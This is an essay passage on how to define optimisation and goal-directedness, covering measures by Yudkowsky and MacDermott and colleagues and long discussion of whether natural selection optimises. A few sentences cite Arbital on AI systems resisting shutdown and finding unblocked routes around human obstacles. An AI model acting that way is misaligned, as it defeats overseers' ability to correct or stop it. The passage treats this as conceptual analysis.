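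Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would go on switching on a heater in a cold room even after someone had converted the heater into a cooler. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a trained AI that no longer learns is usually not an agent, although the system that trains it is. The definition helps to show where a system's goal came from, but it is less helpful to someone dealing with the trained AI, which may pursue that goal very effectively as long as conditions stay the same.

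### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to the prediction-based view. They objected that Kenton's method requires someone to label some variables as the rules governing the others. Given a diagram of the same situation without those labels, the method finds no agent. Their own measure gives a score instead of a yes or no.

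First, one picks a utility function. For each level of expected utility that is possible, one finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. These policies represent agents with the same goal but different levels of skill. One then takes whichever of them best predicts the actual policy π, and compares its predictions with random guessing:

score(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(*d*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

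Here π′ ranges over the model policies, and the sum covers all the system's decisions. For each decision, *d* is the option the system takes, *n* is the number of options, and π′(*d*) is the probability the model gave to *d* in that situation. E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose the cheese is equally often on a mouse's left and right, and the mouse, which can see it, goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. The maximum score is 0.69, which a mouse gets if it always goes to the cheese. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott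 and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

The score also depends on which situations are tested. A mouse that always turns right scores zero here, but would score 0.69 if the cheese were always on the right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest measuring behaviour after interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do.

In one of their experiments, a simulated agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at the goal, much as in Yudkowsky's original definition. They also used a program to search for the utility function that gave the highest score. That score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest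 goal squares and so seemed to have a narrower goal.

Letting a program choose the goal raises Hanson's objection again. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, any policy without randomness can get the maximum score, because a utility function can reward exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness only towards other variables that the investigator selects, such as where the mouse ends up. They warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. A low score doesn't show that a system is harmless, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

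### Whether it matters who is looking

All these tests require the observer to make choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable. The paper adopts an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it, and argues that each of these properties depends on a "reference frame", or set of prior choices. If a person is holding a stick, for example, the boundary could include the stick or only the person. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary.

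*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and argues that looking for goals inside a system has its own problems.

The argument from frames is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to later work. It makes a good case that observers always have to choose a frame, but not that all frames are equally good. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but physics has exact rules for converting between frames, and no such rules exist yet for agency. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which is close to Dennett's standard.

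Dennett didn't think this standard made goals imaginary. *Real Patterns* discusses pictures made of 900 black or white dots, which a program produced by printing five black bars and adding different amounts of noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A picture contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than that, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Giving the picture a short name doesn't count as a shorter description, because a system with a name for every possible picture would need 900 bits per name. Creatures with different senses might not notice the bars, but the bars would still be there. Similarly, an observer may fail to notice a goal that would have shortened the description.

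*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects that data science in practice doesn't fit Dennett's picture of high-level models as compressed records of detailed behaviour, and that this undermines the usual argument that patterns are real. Even if Dennett is right, his argument supports only the first of Yudkowsky's conditions. The second is harder to defend, because it would be strange if a woman stopped optimising once a neuroscientist could predict her behaviour from her neurons. Without the second condition, however, the coin would count as wanting to land heads.

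One solution is to compare only descriptions that take a similar amount of work to use. "It always lands heads" is as easy to use as "it wants heads", so the coin still doesn't count as an optimiser. Simulating a hungry woman's brain takes vastly more work than guessing that she will go to the kitchen, so she still counts. Whether something is an optimiser would then depend on the observer's computing power. This is a fairly mild kind of relativity, since two engineers with similar computers could agree about a machine, provided they first agreed on which goals to consider and whether those goals could change.

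## Borderline cases and where optimisation begins

If we apply the four definitions to the same seven things, they agree only about the chess program.

| | Hits a small target | Settles into a target state | Searches internally | Easiest to predict by its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Depends on the baseline | Yes, weakly | No | No |
| Star forming from dust | Depends on the baseline | Yes, weakly | No | No |
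| Refrigerator | Depends on the baseline | Yes | No | Borderline |
| Bottle cap | Depends on the baseline | No | No | No |
| Thermostat, with its heater | Yes, weakly | Yes | No | Borderline |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the baseline treats every resting place in the bowl as equally likely, the bottom is a tiny target and the ball scores many bits. If the baseline includes gravity, the ball would reach the bottom anyway, so it scores zero. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* suggests something like the second approach: work out what a system does by default, averaged over many starting conditions, and count only departures from that default. A bottle cap then scores zero if the default is a capped bottle, but not if the default is an open one.

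Like the thermostat, the refrigerator is borderline in the last column because its rule is about as short as its goal. The bacterium is a better candidate. *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction, and it tumbles less often if the sugar concentration has been rising for the last few seconds. This rule is also short, but using it to predict where the bacteria will gather would require simulating thousands of tumbles, whereas "they go where the sugar is" predicts this immediately. The bacterium compares the present with the recent past, but it doesn't compare possible moves, so it isn't searching internally.

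The chess program settles into a target state only as part of a larger system, which includes the board and an opponent it can beat.

### Refrigerators and stars

In 2012, a reader of *Optimization* objected that counting states is the same as measuring entropy, which would make refrigerators and oil refineries powerful optimisers. The reader did not find a machine that could cool Antarctica frightening. The numbers support the objection, since cooling a litre of water from 20°C to 4°C lowers its entropy by about 235 joules per kelvin, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ bits, while forty perfect chess moves came to about 205 bits.

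Yudkowsky partly answered this in *Measuring Optimization Power* by distinguishing physical entropy from entropy relative to a preference ordering. Someone who wants cold water doesn't care how its molecules are arranged, so every arrangement below 5°C is equally good. But treating them as equal doesn't reduce the refrigerator's score by much. If the baseline is a litre of water standing in a warm kitchen, the chance that random molecular motion will cool it to 4°C is about 1 in 2 to the power of 7 × 10²³, so the refrigerator still scores about 7 × 10²³ bits. If the baseline is an unheated larder that is cold enough one day in four, the refrigerator scores 2 bits. The preference is the same in both cases, so the choice of baseline determines whether the refrigerator outscores a chess champion.

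Another reader thought a refinery should be judged by how many kinds of input it can handle, so that a perfect one could turn landfill rubbish into valuable goods. Someone replied that the score counts only what a refinery actually processes. Both were right about Yudkowsky's view, because his verbal definition requires success from a range of starting conditions, but his formula doesn't include the width of that range.

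Yudkowsky denied that stars are optimisation processes or the products of strong ones. A reader pointed out that countless dust clouds never become stars, so perhaps star formation is a kind of selection. Yudkowsky replied that picking one cloud in a million amounts to at most 20 bits, far too little to produce machinery as complex as the smallest bacterium's. *Selection vs Control* similarly argues that a filter that simply accepts some things and rejects others can't achieve much in a single pass, and that selection becomes powerful only when repeated.

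Another reader argued that stars do optimise, because they maximise the production of entropy. Someone objected that stars don't plan, but natural selection doesn't plan either. A more convincing objection is that gravity and gas pressure already explain the star. In Yudkowsky's formula, this means including gravity in the baseline. But natural selection is also a physical process, and he wanted to leave it out of the baseline so that organisms would score highly. The formula gives no reason to treat the two differently, because one has to decide which of them is optimising before using it.

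### Two computers on the Moon

In a comment on *Optimization*, Will Pearson imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, both running software that could make them extremely powerful. Only one has enough chemical energy and heat around it to work its way up to nuclear fusion and escape. Pearson asked whether the energy is part of the optimisation process, and how much of the universe one has to include before the power of a process has a single value. He had the same difficulty with people. Given a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, he thought he might be able to build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he would probably manage only a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle.

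Ben Jones replied that he would judge optimisation by its results. By that standard, the first computer is powerful and the second is powerless, although they are identical. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* disliked this kind of conclusion. The commenter's example was a brilliant AI with sensors and electricity, but no internet connection, robot arm or human contact. It could only think about what it would do if it could act, so a definition based on steering the world would exclude it.

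In a related discussion, someone asked how one would tell a Deep Blue that had no way to act from a heavy metal box. Another reader joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player but couldn't communicate. Anyone who ignores results needs other evidence. For the Moon computers, one could read their software or connect both to the same power supply and see what they did, but the tree would fail both tests.

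Another suggestion was to compare programs by what they achieve with equal resources. By that measure, Pearson's computers have equally good programs but unequal power. This answers most of his question, but not the part about where the process ends. A cleverer program might use energy in the surrounding rock that a simpler one could not, so what counts as a resource depends partly on the program.

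The definition based on internal search treats both computers alike if their software searches. Flint's definition treats them differently because it applies to each computer together with its surroundings. The software is the better guide for someone deciding whether to dig up the second computer, since the computer's harmless record shows only that it was short of energy.

### Whether feedback is enough

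A thermostat senses the temperature, acts on it and senses it again. This kind of feedback doesn't guarantee that a system will settle. Suppose a controller can heat and cool a room, and each minute it changes the temperature by *k* times the current error, in the opposite direction. An error of *d* degrees then becomes (1 − *k*)*d*. If the room starts 10 degrees too warm and *k* is 0.3, the error falls to 7, then 4.9, then 3.4 degrees. If *k* is 2, the room keeps alternating between 10 degrees too warm and 10 degrees too cold. If *k* is 2.5, it goes from 10 degrees too warm to 15 too cold and then 22.5 too warm. All three controllers use feedback, but only the first makes the room an optimising system in Flint's sense.

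Feedback can achieve a lot with simple machinery. One of Yudkowsky's readers had programmed a simulated robot that walks over rough ground and hunts for particles of food, and insisted that it didn't plan, predict, learn or optimise. The reader also pointed out that a plan without feedback is fragile. If you give someone a list of turns but not their destination, a single closed street can leave them lost.

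*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses the thermostat as a central example of something that doesn't search. This limits what a thermostat can do. If someone leaves a window open in January, it will run the heater all day, but it won't close the window. Feedback is enough to keep one quantity steady by one fixed means, but not to find a different means. The thermostat therefore counts as an optimiser under any definition that requires only reliable results.

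### Four proposed dividing lines

In *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target*, a 2012 discussion, a reader asked for a definition of an optimisation process that includes human minds, Deep Blue and evolution, but excludes a rock on the ground and water running downhill. Another participant proposed watching a process act on many different systems and keeping only the goals it advanced in all of them. The process would count as an optimisation process if this left a narrow target that correctly predicted what the process would do to a new system.

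Everything in the table except the bottle cap could pass this test, including the ball and the star. The participant accepted this and said that gravity optimises for bringing masses together, though not very powerfully, since it often gets stuck. The reader who had asked the question replied that gravity is extremely powerful if its target is to move things in straight lines through curved spacetime. So the test is too broad unless something limits which targets count. It also wrongly excludes a process that acts only once, such as a program that someone writes for one problem and then deletes.

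A predictable process can still count as an optimisation process. Researchers have written a program that plays perfect draughts from the normal starting position. Yudkowsky regarded it as the most powerful possible optimiser for that game, though a commenter might say that its moves are as automatic as water flowing downhill. The program always starts from the same position, but it has to cope with whatever its opponents do.

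The same participant also suggested a test much like Flint's later idea of retargetability. An AI that makes paperclips might be just as good at making shoes, whereas nobody can give gravity a new goal. This excludes the ball, the star and the bottle cap. The chess program passes, because a programmer could reverse its scoring so that it plays to lose, but so does any thermostat with a dial. The bacterium probably fails, since its sensors and its response to sugar are built in. Natural selection fails too, because nobody can reprogram it to make paperclips. The test would also exclude a very capable machine whose goal was too entangled with its other workings to change, even though that machine would be just as effective as one with a replaceable goal, and harder to correct.

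A stricter proposal requires a model of consequences. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a system as consequentialist if it chooses actions because it predicts that they will lead to outcomes it prefers. A chess program that looks far ahead qualifies, at least for chess. A program that has learned the video game Pong might not, because it may only be repeating whatever won before. The entry calls such systems "pseudoconsequentialist" and includes natural selection among them. A rat that has learned a series of turns in a maze may also be pseudoconsequentialist. Its route works while the maze stays the same, but if someone moves a wall, the rat can't find a new route by predicting where each turn leads.

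Only the chess program in the table passes this test. An air conditioner produces cold air because people selected a design that would, so the people did the forecasting. The requirement is clear, but it excludes natural selection, which Yudkowsky's term was meant to cover. It may also miss some dangerous systems. Arbital says that arguments about the strategies an AI might use to pursue its goals, such as resisting shutdown, generally depend only on pseudoconsequentialism.

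Yudkowsky also cared about how many domains an optimisation process could handle. He compared an asteroid heading for Earth with a tiger. With enough warning, people could divert the asteroid using a can of black paint, and it would do nothing to counter them. A tiger will follow someone who runs or dodges, and wait below if they climb a tree, but poisoned meat is outside the range of things it can deal with. Deep Blue had a similar weakness, since Kasparov could have stopped it by knocking it off the table.

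Nothing in the table has this kind of reach. Requiring it for optimisation would wrongly exclude even Deep Blue, but Yudkowsky intended it as a test for intelligence. He wrote that optimisation isn't very interesting until it has to cross several domains or unfamiliar ones. It is also hard to say what counts as a separate domain. The reader in the 2012 discussion complained that one could make a process look versatile by dividing its target into many smaller targets. The other participant answered that an investor doesn't diversify by buying shares in the same company one dollar at a time. That reply addresses the most obvious trick, but it doesn't settle whether chess and draughts are one domain or two.

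### A sharp line or a matter of degree

Suppose an engineer keeps improving a thermostat. She adds a motor that opens the window, then a rule for choosing between the window and the heater, then a weather forecast. Finally, she adds a program that predicts the effect of every combination of settings and chooses the cheapest one that keeps the room comfortable. Each change makes the room more likely to stay at the right temperature, and it seems arbitrary to say that optimisation began with any one of them.

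Several writers have accepted this conclusion. The participant who proposed the first two tests eventually called gravity an optimisation process, "technically speaking", though this went against some of his intuitions. In the discussion of his draft *Introduction to Optimization*, Altair also counted balls rolling into basins and thought solar flares would probably qualify. He expected the really dangerous AIs to be agents, which he regarded as a special kind of optimiser. Search is also a matter of degree, since a program can compare two options or two billion. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked at what point between flowing water and firing neurons a process stops being simple and deterministic.

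The best argument for a sharp line is that the device could only follow rules the engineer had written until her last change, but afterwards it can use a combination of settings that nobody has tried. This affects what happens when people get in its way. Arbital warns that if people block one route to an outcome that an AI is optimising for, the next-best route is often a very similar one that they forgot to block. By contrast, if someone disconnects the original thermostat's heater, the thermostat keeps sending the signal to switch the heater on.

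This difference is real, but it doesn't measure power. The improved thermostat is on the same side of the line as a superintelligence, even though it can only open a window. The line helps to predict whether a system will find its way around an obstacle, while a scale is more useful for estimating how much the system can change. A safety inspector would need both, because the line alone would require her to treat every chess program as a serious risk. If she only counted states, she would rate refrigerators as more dangerous than chess programs.

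## Does natural selection optimise anything?

Yudkowsky designed the term "optimisation process" to cover natural selection, but he didn't think selection was good at optimising. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), he called it an "accidental optimization process" that started one day in a tidal pool. It takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He took selection's implicit preference to be for more efficient replicators, but added that evolution has no consistent utility function, so it is only approximately an optimisation process.

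### Many processes and no planner

Yudkowsky's essay *An Alien God* (2007) uses the human eye to illustrate selection's lack of foresight, where his 2002 paper had used an imaginary eye. The nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass back through the retina. No single mutation could both turn the cells round and reroute the nerves, and an animal with only half the change would be blind.

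The essay also explains some of nature's cruelty. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A painless death would not change how many offspring they have, so a gene for painless death has no tendency to spread.

Selection also works in opposite directions in different species. Foxes have jaws suited to catching rabbits, and rabbits have legs suited to escaping from foxes. Nobody designs a toaster this way, with one part that brings electricity to the coils and another that keeps it away. Yudkowsky concluded that there are as many "evolutions" as there are breeding populations. So if selection has a preference ordering, it must have separate ones for foxes and rabbits.

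He compared the spread of genes to water flowing downhill, an example that a reader in 2012 wanted a definition of optimisation to exclude. The water always loses height, but biologists have argued since 1930 about whether there is any quantity that natural selection always increases.

### Fisher's theorem

If natural selection optimises anything, the obvious candidate is the average fitness of a population. In 1930, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness (the average squared distance from the mean).

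Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two types that reproduce without sex. One type leaves 1.1 offspring on average and the other leaves 1.0, so mean fitness is 1.05. Both types are 0.05 from the mean, so the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up 0.55/1.05 of the population, or 52.38%, and mean fitness is 1.0524. If one counts in whole generations, the theorem becomes

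rise in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness,

and 0.0025/1.05 is indeed 0.0024.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives this from a more general formula, the Price equation, which splits the change in any trait's average into a part that depends on how the trait covaries with fitness and a part that depends on mutation. If the trait is fitness itself, the first part is the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, which can't be negative. So if there is no mutation and each type's fitness stays the same, mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types is left.

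The rise slows as this happens. When the fitter type reaches 90% of the population, the variance is only 0.0009. Mutation can also reverse the rise. In the first generation of the example, mean fitness would fall if more than about 4.5% of the fitter type's offspring mutated into the other type.

### Only part of the change

Most geneticists took Fisher to be describing the whole change in mean fitness. They found many cases in which mean fitness doesn't behave as he seemed to claim, and concluded that his theorem held only under special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that they had misread him. George Price split the change into two parts:

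- the change from the new gene frequencies, if every gene kept the effect on fitness that it had before;
- the change from the genes' new effects on fitness.

Fisher's theorem concerns only the first part, which he attributed to natural selection. He attributed the second part to changes in the environment, which for him included the weather, crowding, rival species and the other genes in the population. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011), Warren Ewens gave the first full and clear proof of this version in 1989.

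The second part can outweigh the first, because selection changes the environment too. *The purpose of adaptation* describes a population in which selfish individuals always do better than the others, but everyone does worse as selfishness spreads. Suppose a share *p* of the population is selfish, and selfish individuals leave 1.2 − 0.2*p* offspring each while the others leave 1.1 − 0.2*p*. When half the population is selfish, the two types have fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0, as before. Selection again raises the share of the fitter type to 52.38%, which adds 0.0024 to mean fitness. But the extra selfishness lowers every individual's fitness by 0.0048, so mean fitness falls from 1.05 to 1.0476. If the population starts with almost no selfish members, mean fitness declines from 1.1 to 1.0 as they take over, even though Fisher's theorem is true in every generation.

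Fisher expected the two parts to roughly cancel. He measured fitness as a rate of growth, and a species can't grow or shrink for ever, so its average growth rate must stay close to zero. Frank calls this an approximate conservation law. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes Fisher's opinion that evolution in "associated organisms" probably matters more than changes in climate. Yudkowsky's foxes and rabbits fit this description. If faster rabbits and faster foxes both replace slower ones, the foxes may catch as many rabbits as ever.

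Price thought Fisher's theorem was correct but less important than Fisher had believed. Selection always makes a species fitter for the conditions of a moment earlier, but the standard of fitness then changes, and mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". Price wanted a theorem about improvement by a fixed standard, and regretted that nobody had one.

This matters for Yudkowsky's definition because it requires a preference ordering. Fisher's theorem provides an ordering at each moment, but not one that lasts. The faster rabbits would probably do better than their ancestors against the ancestral foxes, so they have improved by that standard. But somebody has to choose the standard, and the selfish population gets worse by the most natural one.

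The theorem is also too general to identify optimisation. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) proves that the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the mix of types changes, when speed is measured using a suitable distance. He concludes that variance causes change but not necessarily progress. His equations can describe any set of positive quantities whose rates of change depend only on their current sizes. For example, they can describe the amounts of several chemicals reacting in a flask, with each chemical's growth rate as its "fitness", but nobody would call the reaction an optimisation process for that reason.

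### When mean fitness falls or goes nowhere

The picture of selection as a climber comes largely from Fisher's rival, the geneticist Sewall Wright. He imagined a landscape in which each position is a possible set of gene frequencies and the height is the population's mean fitness. Selection moves a population up the nearest hill, where it may get stuck even if a higher hill lies across the valley. The human retina looks like an example of getting stuck on a lower hill. Wright thought chance fluctuations in small, isolated populations could carry some of them across the valley.

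Wright often cited Fisher's theorem to support this picture, which Fisher rejected. According to Frank, Fisher objected that selection acts on individuals, not on the average condition of a species. Fisher also wrote that having a quantity that never decreases "is not a general property of natural populations".

The mathematician P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that such a landscape need not exist when fitness depends on two genes. Even if the fitness of every combination is fixed, mean fitness can fall under selection, because sexual reproduction can break up good combinations faster than selection spreads them. Suppose organisms carry one copy of each of two genes, which are shuffled freely in mating. Half the population has the combination AB, with a fitness of 1.1, and half has ab, with a fitness of 1.0. The mixed combinations, Ab and aB, have a fitness of 0.8. Selection raises the share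 of AB among the parents to about 52%. But about half of all matings are between AB and ab, and half the offspring of those matings are mixed, so mixed combinations make up about a quarter of the next generation. Mean fitness falls from 1.05 to 0.99.

In other cases a population cycles through the same states. In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported that male side-blotched lizards in California play a version of rock-paper-scissors. Orange-throated males are aggressive and take females from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males look like females and mate secretly in the orange males' large territories. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep the yellow males away. Each type therefore does well when the type it beats is common, and over several years each spread and then declined as the next took over.

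In a simplified model, mean fitness stays the same even though selection never stops. Each type's fitness is 1, plus a tenth of the share of the type it beats, minus a tenth of the share of the type that beats it. If 50% of males are orange, 30% blue and 20% yellow, their fitnesses are 1.01, 0.97 and 1.02, and the mean is 1. The variance is 0.0004, so by Fisher's theorem selection adds 0.0004 to mean fitness. But the mean in this model is 1 whatever the shares are, so the changing competition must take away exactly as much as selection adds.

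Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of case in *Optimization*, where he wrote that one version of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and that a system going through such a cycle is not optimising. He allowed an exception for cycles whose intermediate states are valuable in themselves. A commenter gave the example of a prisoner whose jailer offers a choice of food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner will choose a different one each time, but benefits from every choice. Another commenter suggested asking whether a full cycle leaves one worse off than staying still would have. The model lizards are neither worse nor better off after a full cycle.

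Flint's definition could give a different answer, because the whole cycle could be the target set if populations knocked off it tended to return. Even on Yudkowsky's definition, the verdict applies only to throat colour. Lizards' eyes focus well because selection repeatedly removed worse ones, and it continues to do so whichever colour is winning. It makes more sense to ask whether selection is optimising a particular trait in a particular population than whether it optimises at all.

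### Improving fitness and maximising it

Mathematical geneticists now generally accept that Fisher's theorem is true but, following Price, doubt that it has much biological significance, as *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* reports. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen disagrees. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that the part of the change covered by the theorem is the only part that selection causes. He divides the change in mean fitness into three:

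- **Changed frequencies.** Some genes become more common, while each keeps its present average effect on fitness.
- **Changed combinations.** The same genes come together in different ways.
- **Changed circumstances.** A given combination becomes more or less fit than before.

Grafen excludes the third because it happens after selection has acted, and future events can't affect selection. Price had been disappointed that the theorem left such changes out, but Grafen sees the omission as a consequence of selection's lack of foresight, which is what makes selection a scientific explanation of design.

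Grafen excludes the second because it can happen without selection. If plants fertilise themselves, the proportion with two different versions of a gene halves each generation. If the plants with two different versions are shorter than the average of the two pure types, the population gets taller, even if every plant leaves the same number of offspring. The fall in mean fitness in the AB example is also mostly of this kind, so he would not attribute it to selection.

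What remains can never be negative, and Grafen regards this as the mathematical form of Darwin's claim that selection improves organisms. He also values the theorem because it shows what selection improves. If an animal can live longer by having fewer young, it isn't obvious how to weigh survival against fertility. Fisher's definition of fitness provides the weights, and the theorem confirms that selection increases fitness defined this way.

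This answers Price well on what selection does at each moment, but it doesn't provide the fixed standard he wanted. Selection can increase fitness at every step and still leave it lower than at the start if the environment is getting worse.

Grafen's 2018 paper leaves aside a stronger idea, that organisms act as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. Fisher used his theorem to justify this idea, according to *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*. In a long-running project called formal Darwinism, Grafen has tried to prove links between changes in gene frequencies and organisms that behave like maximisers. For example, if no gene frequencies are changing, and no new strategy would spread if it appeared, then every organism must already be doing as well as it can.

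The philosopher Samir Okasha examined this project in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He distinguished between treating an organism as an agent with a goal and treating selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. He thought the first could be legitimate, but only if the organism's traits work together towards a single goal. He also argued that no general theorem guarantees that selection produces organisms that maximise their fitness.

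Sickle-cell disease shows how large the gap can be. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with two copies have a fitness of 0.2, and people with none have a fitness of 0.9. The variant then stops changing in frequency when it makes up one ninth of all copies of the gene. At that point, 79% of children are born with no protection, just over 1% are born with the disease, and only about a fifth have one copy, the fittest combination.

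This example doesn't contradict Grafen's link, because his second condition isn't met: a new gene that protected everyone would spread if it appeared. But this means the link describes a state in which selection could cause no further change, and it gives no reason to expect that real populations will reach that state.

Okasha's requirement that traits work together can also fail. Price and Grafen both assume normal inheritance, in which each copy of a gene has an even chance of reaching a given offspring, but some genes have a better chance. Male house mice with one copy of a set of genes called the *t* haplotype can pass it to about 90% of their offspring, although males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. The haplotype spreads at the mice's expense, so a mouse that carries it isn't built to maximise its own reproduction.

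The maximising view works best when both copies of a gene have an equal chance of being passed on, conditions change slowly and the fittest design can breed true. Biologists who study wing shape or clutch size can often assume all three, which helps explain why the view is so useful in practice.

### How many bits selection can gain

Even if selection has no lasting goal, we can ask how strongly it steers. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that an organism's genetic make-up would occur by chance. Almost half a century later, Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic to score optimisation power. Kimura estimated that higher animals had gained about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began, or about one bit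 every five years.

Kimura based this on the deaths and lost offspring that selection requires. J. B. S. Haldane had shown that the number of deaths needed to spread a gene through a whole population doesn't depend on how strong selection is. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains that Kimura noticed this loss, counted in halvings of the population, equals the information gained in bits. If a gene starts in one individual in 1,024, spreading it to everyone gains 10 bits, and the loss is equivalent to halving the population ten times.

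Yudkowsky used similar reasoning in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has reduced the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is 3 bits. He estimated roughly 1 bit per generation for mammals, shared among all the genes in the population.

He then calculated how much information selection could protect from copying errors. He assumed that each harmful mutation eventually causes one death, since a mild mutation spreads to more individuals before it kills any. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation, so he thought 1 bit of selection could maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases. At 2 bits per base, that is 25 megabytes, or about a thirtieth of the human genome.

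The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a limit on how much information selection can supply doesn't limit how much DNA can be useful. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution can copy a useful gene and then modify the copy, which takes less information than the resulting working DNA could hold. But he replied that every working base still needs protection from errors. Aaronson accepted that this was a stronger argument, and wondered whether genomes could contain something like the error-correcting codes that computers use.

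Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check his calculation of how much information natural selection could maintain, and the results didn't match. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and found that the amount rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a warning to his essay and asked readers not to cite the calculation.

A summary on the LessWrong wiki explains the mistake. One death can remove many harmful mutations, because the individuals with the most harmful mutations are the most likely to die. If individuals have 10,000 harmful mutations on average, the number typically varies by about 100 between individuals. Removing the half of the population with the most mutations then reduces the average by about 80, whereas Yudkowsky's argument allowed for about one. Sex is essential to this, because it keeps bringing harmful mutations together in the same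 individuals. According to the summary, the result assumes random mating and perfect elimination of the least fit.

Yudkowsky still thought that about 1 bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution, and that only his calculation had failed. But the theoretical limit on the rate was also too strict. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general limit. It compares the probabilities of a population's possible states with and without selection, and measures the difference in bits using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Garrabrant also used in his measure of optimisation.

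Natural selection has a well-defined baseline, because a geneticist can remove selection from a model and leave mutation and chance in place. Biologists can also approximate this baseline in a laboratory by putting random DNA into yeast or bacteria and measuring how strongly it switches on a gene.

The measure doesn't require a preference ordering, so it can't show that anything has improved. If half of a large population is selfish, the selfish type would have a 50% probability of eventually taking over by chance alone. Selection makes this almost certain, a gain of about 1 bit, even though everyone ends up with fewer offspring.

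The new limit on the information gained in one generation is

*k* × *N* × *C*,

where *N* is the size of the population and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. *C* is the cost of selection, which measures how much fitness varies between individuals. For two equally common types with fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0, *C* is about 0.0016 bits. The older theories made this the limit for the whole population. By the new formula, an asexual population of 1,000 could gain up to 1.6 bits.

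Populations get close to the limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If one individual in 100 has a useful gene, the gene has a 1% probability of eventually spreading to everyone by chance alone. If only that individual is allowed to breed, the gene takes over at once, and the population gains log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits at a cost of 6.6. Most of that cost comes from making the gene spread faster, which has no effect on the final result. Weak selection changes the probability only slightly, but can gain up to *N* bits for each unit of cost. Kimura's limit was too strict because his theory left out chance, and so covered only selection with a high cost per bit.

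Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes that each had a small effect on one trait. Selection maintained about 88 bits of information in total, or less than a tenth of a bit per gene. Selection would be hard to detect at any one gene, but its combined effect kept the trait far from where chance would have left it.

For a population of 10,000 with a modest cost of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, our ancestors could have gained 6 × 10⁸ bits in a million generations, which is a tenth of the genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

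## Does a human mind fit the definition?

Yudkowsky counted people as optimisation processes, but only approximately. He wrote in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that people, like natural selection, have no consistent utility function. The term "optimisation process" describes the kind of work that people and evolution do, even if they do it imperfectly. Readers of his later essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* disagreed about whether the approximation was close enough to be useful.

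### Steering and maximising

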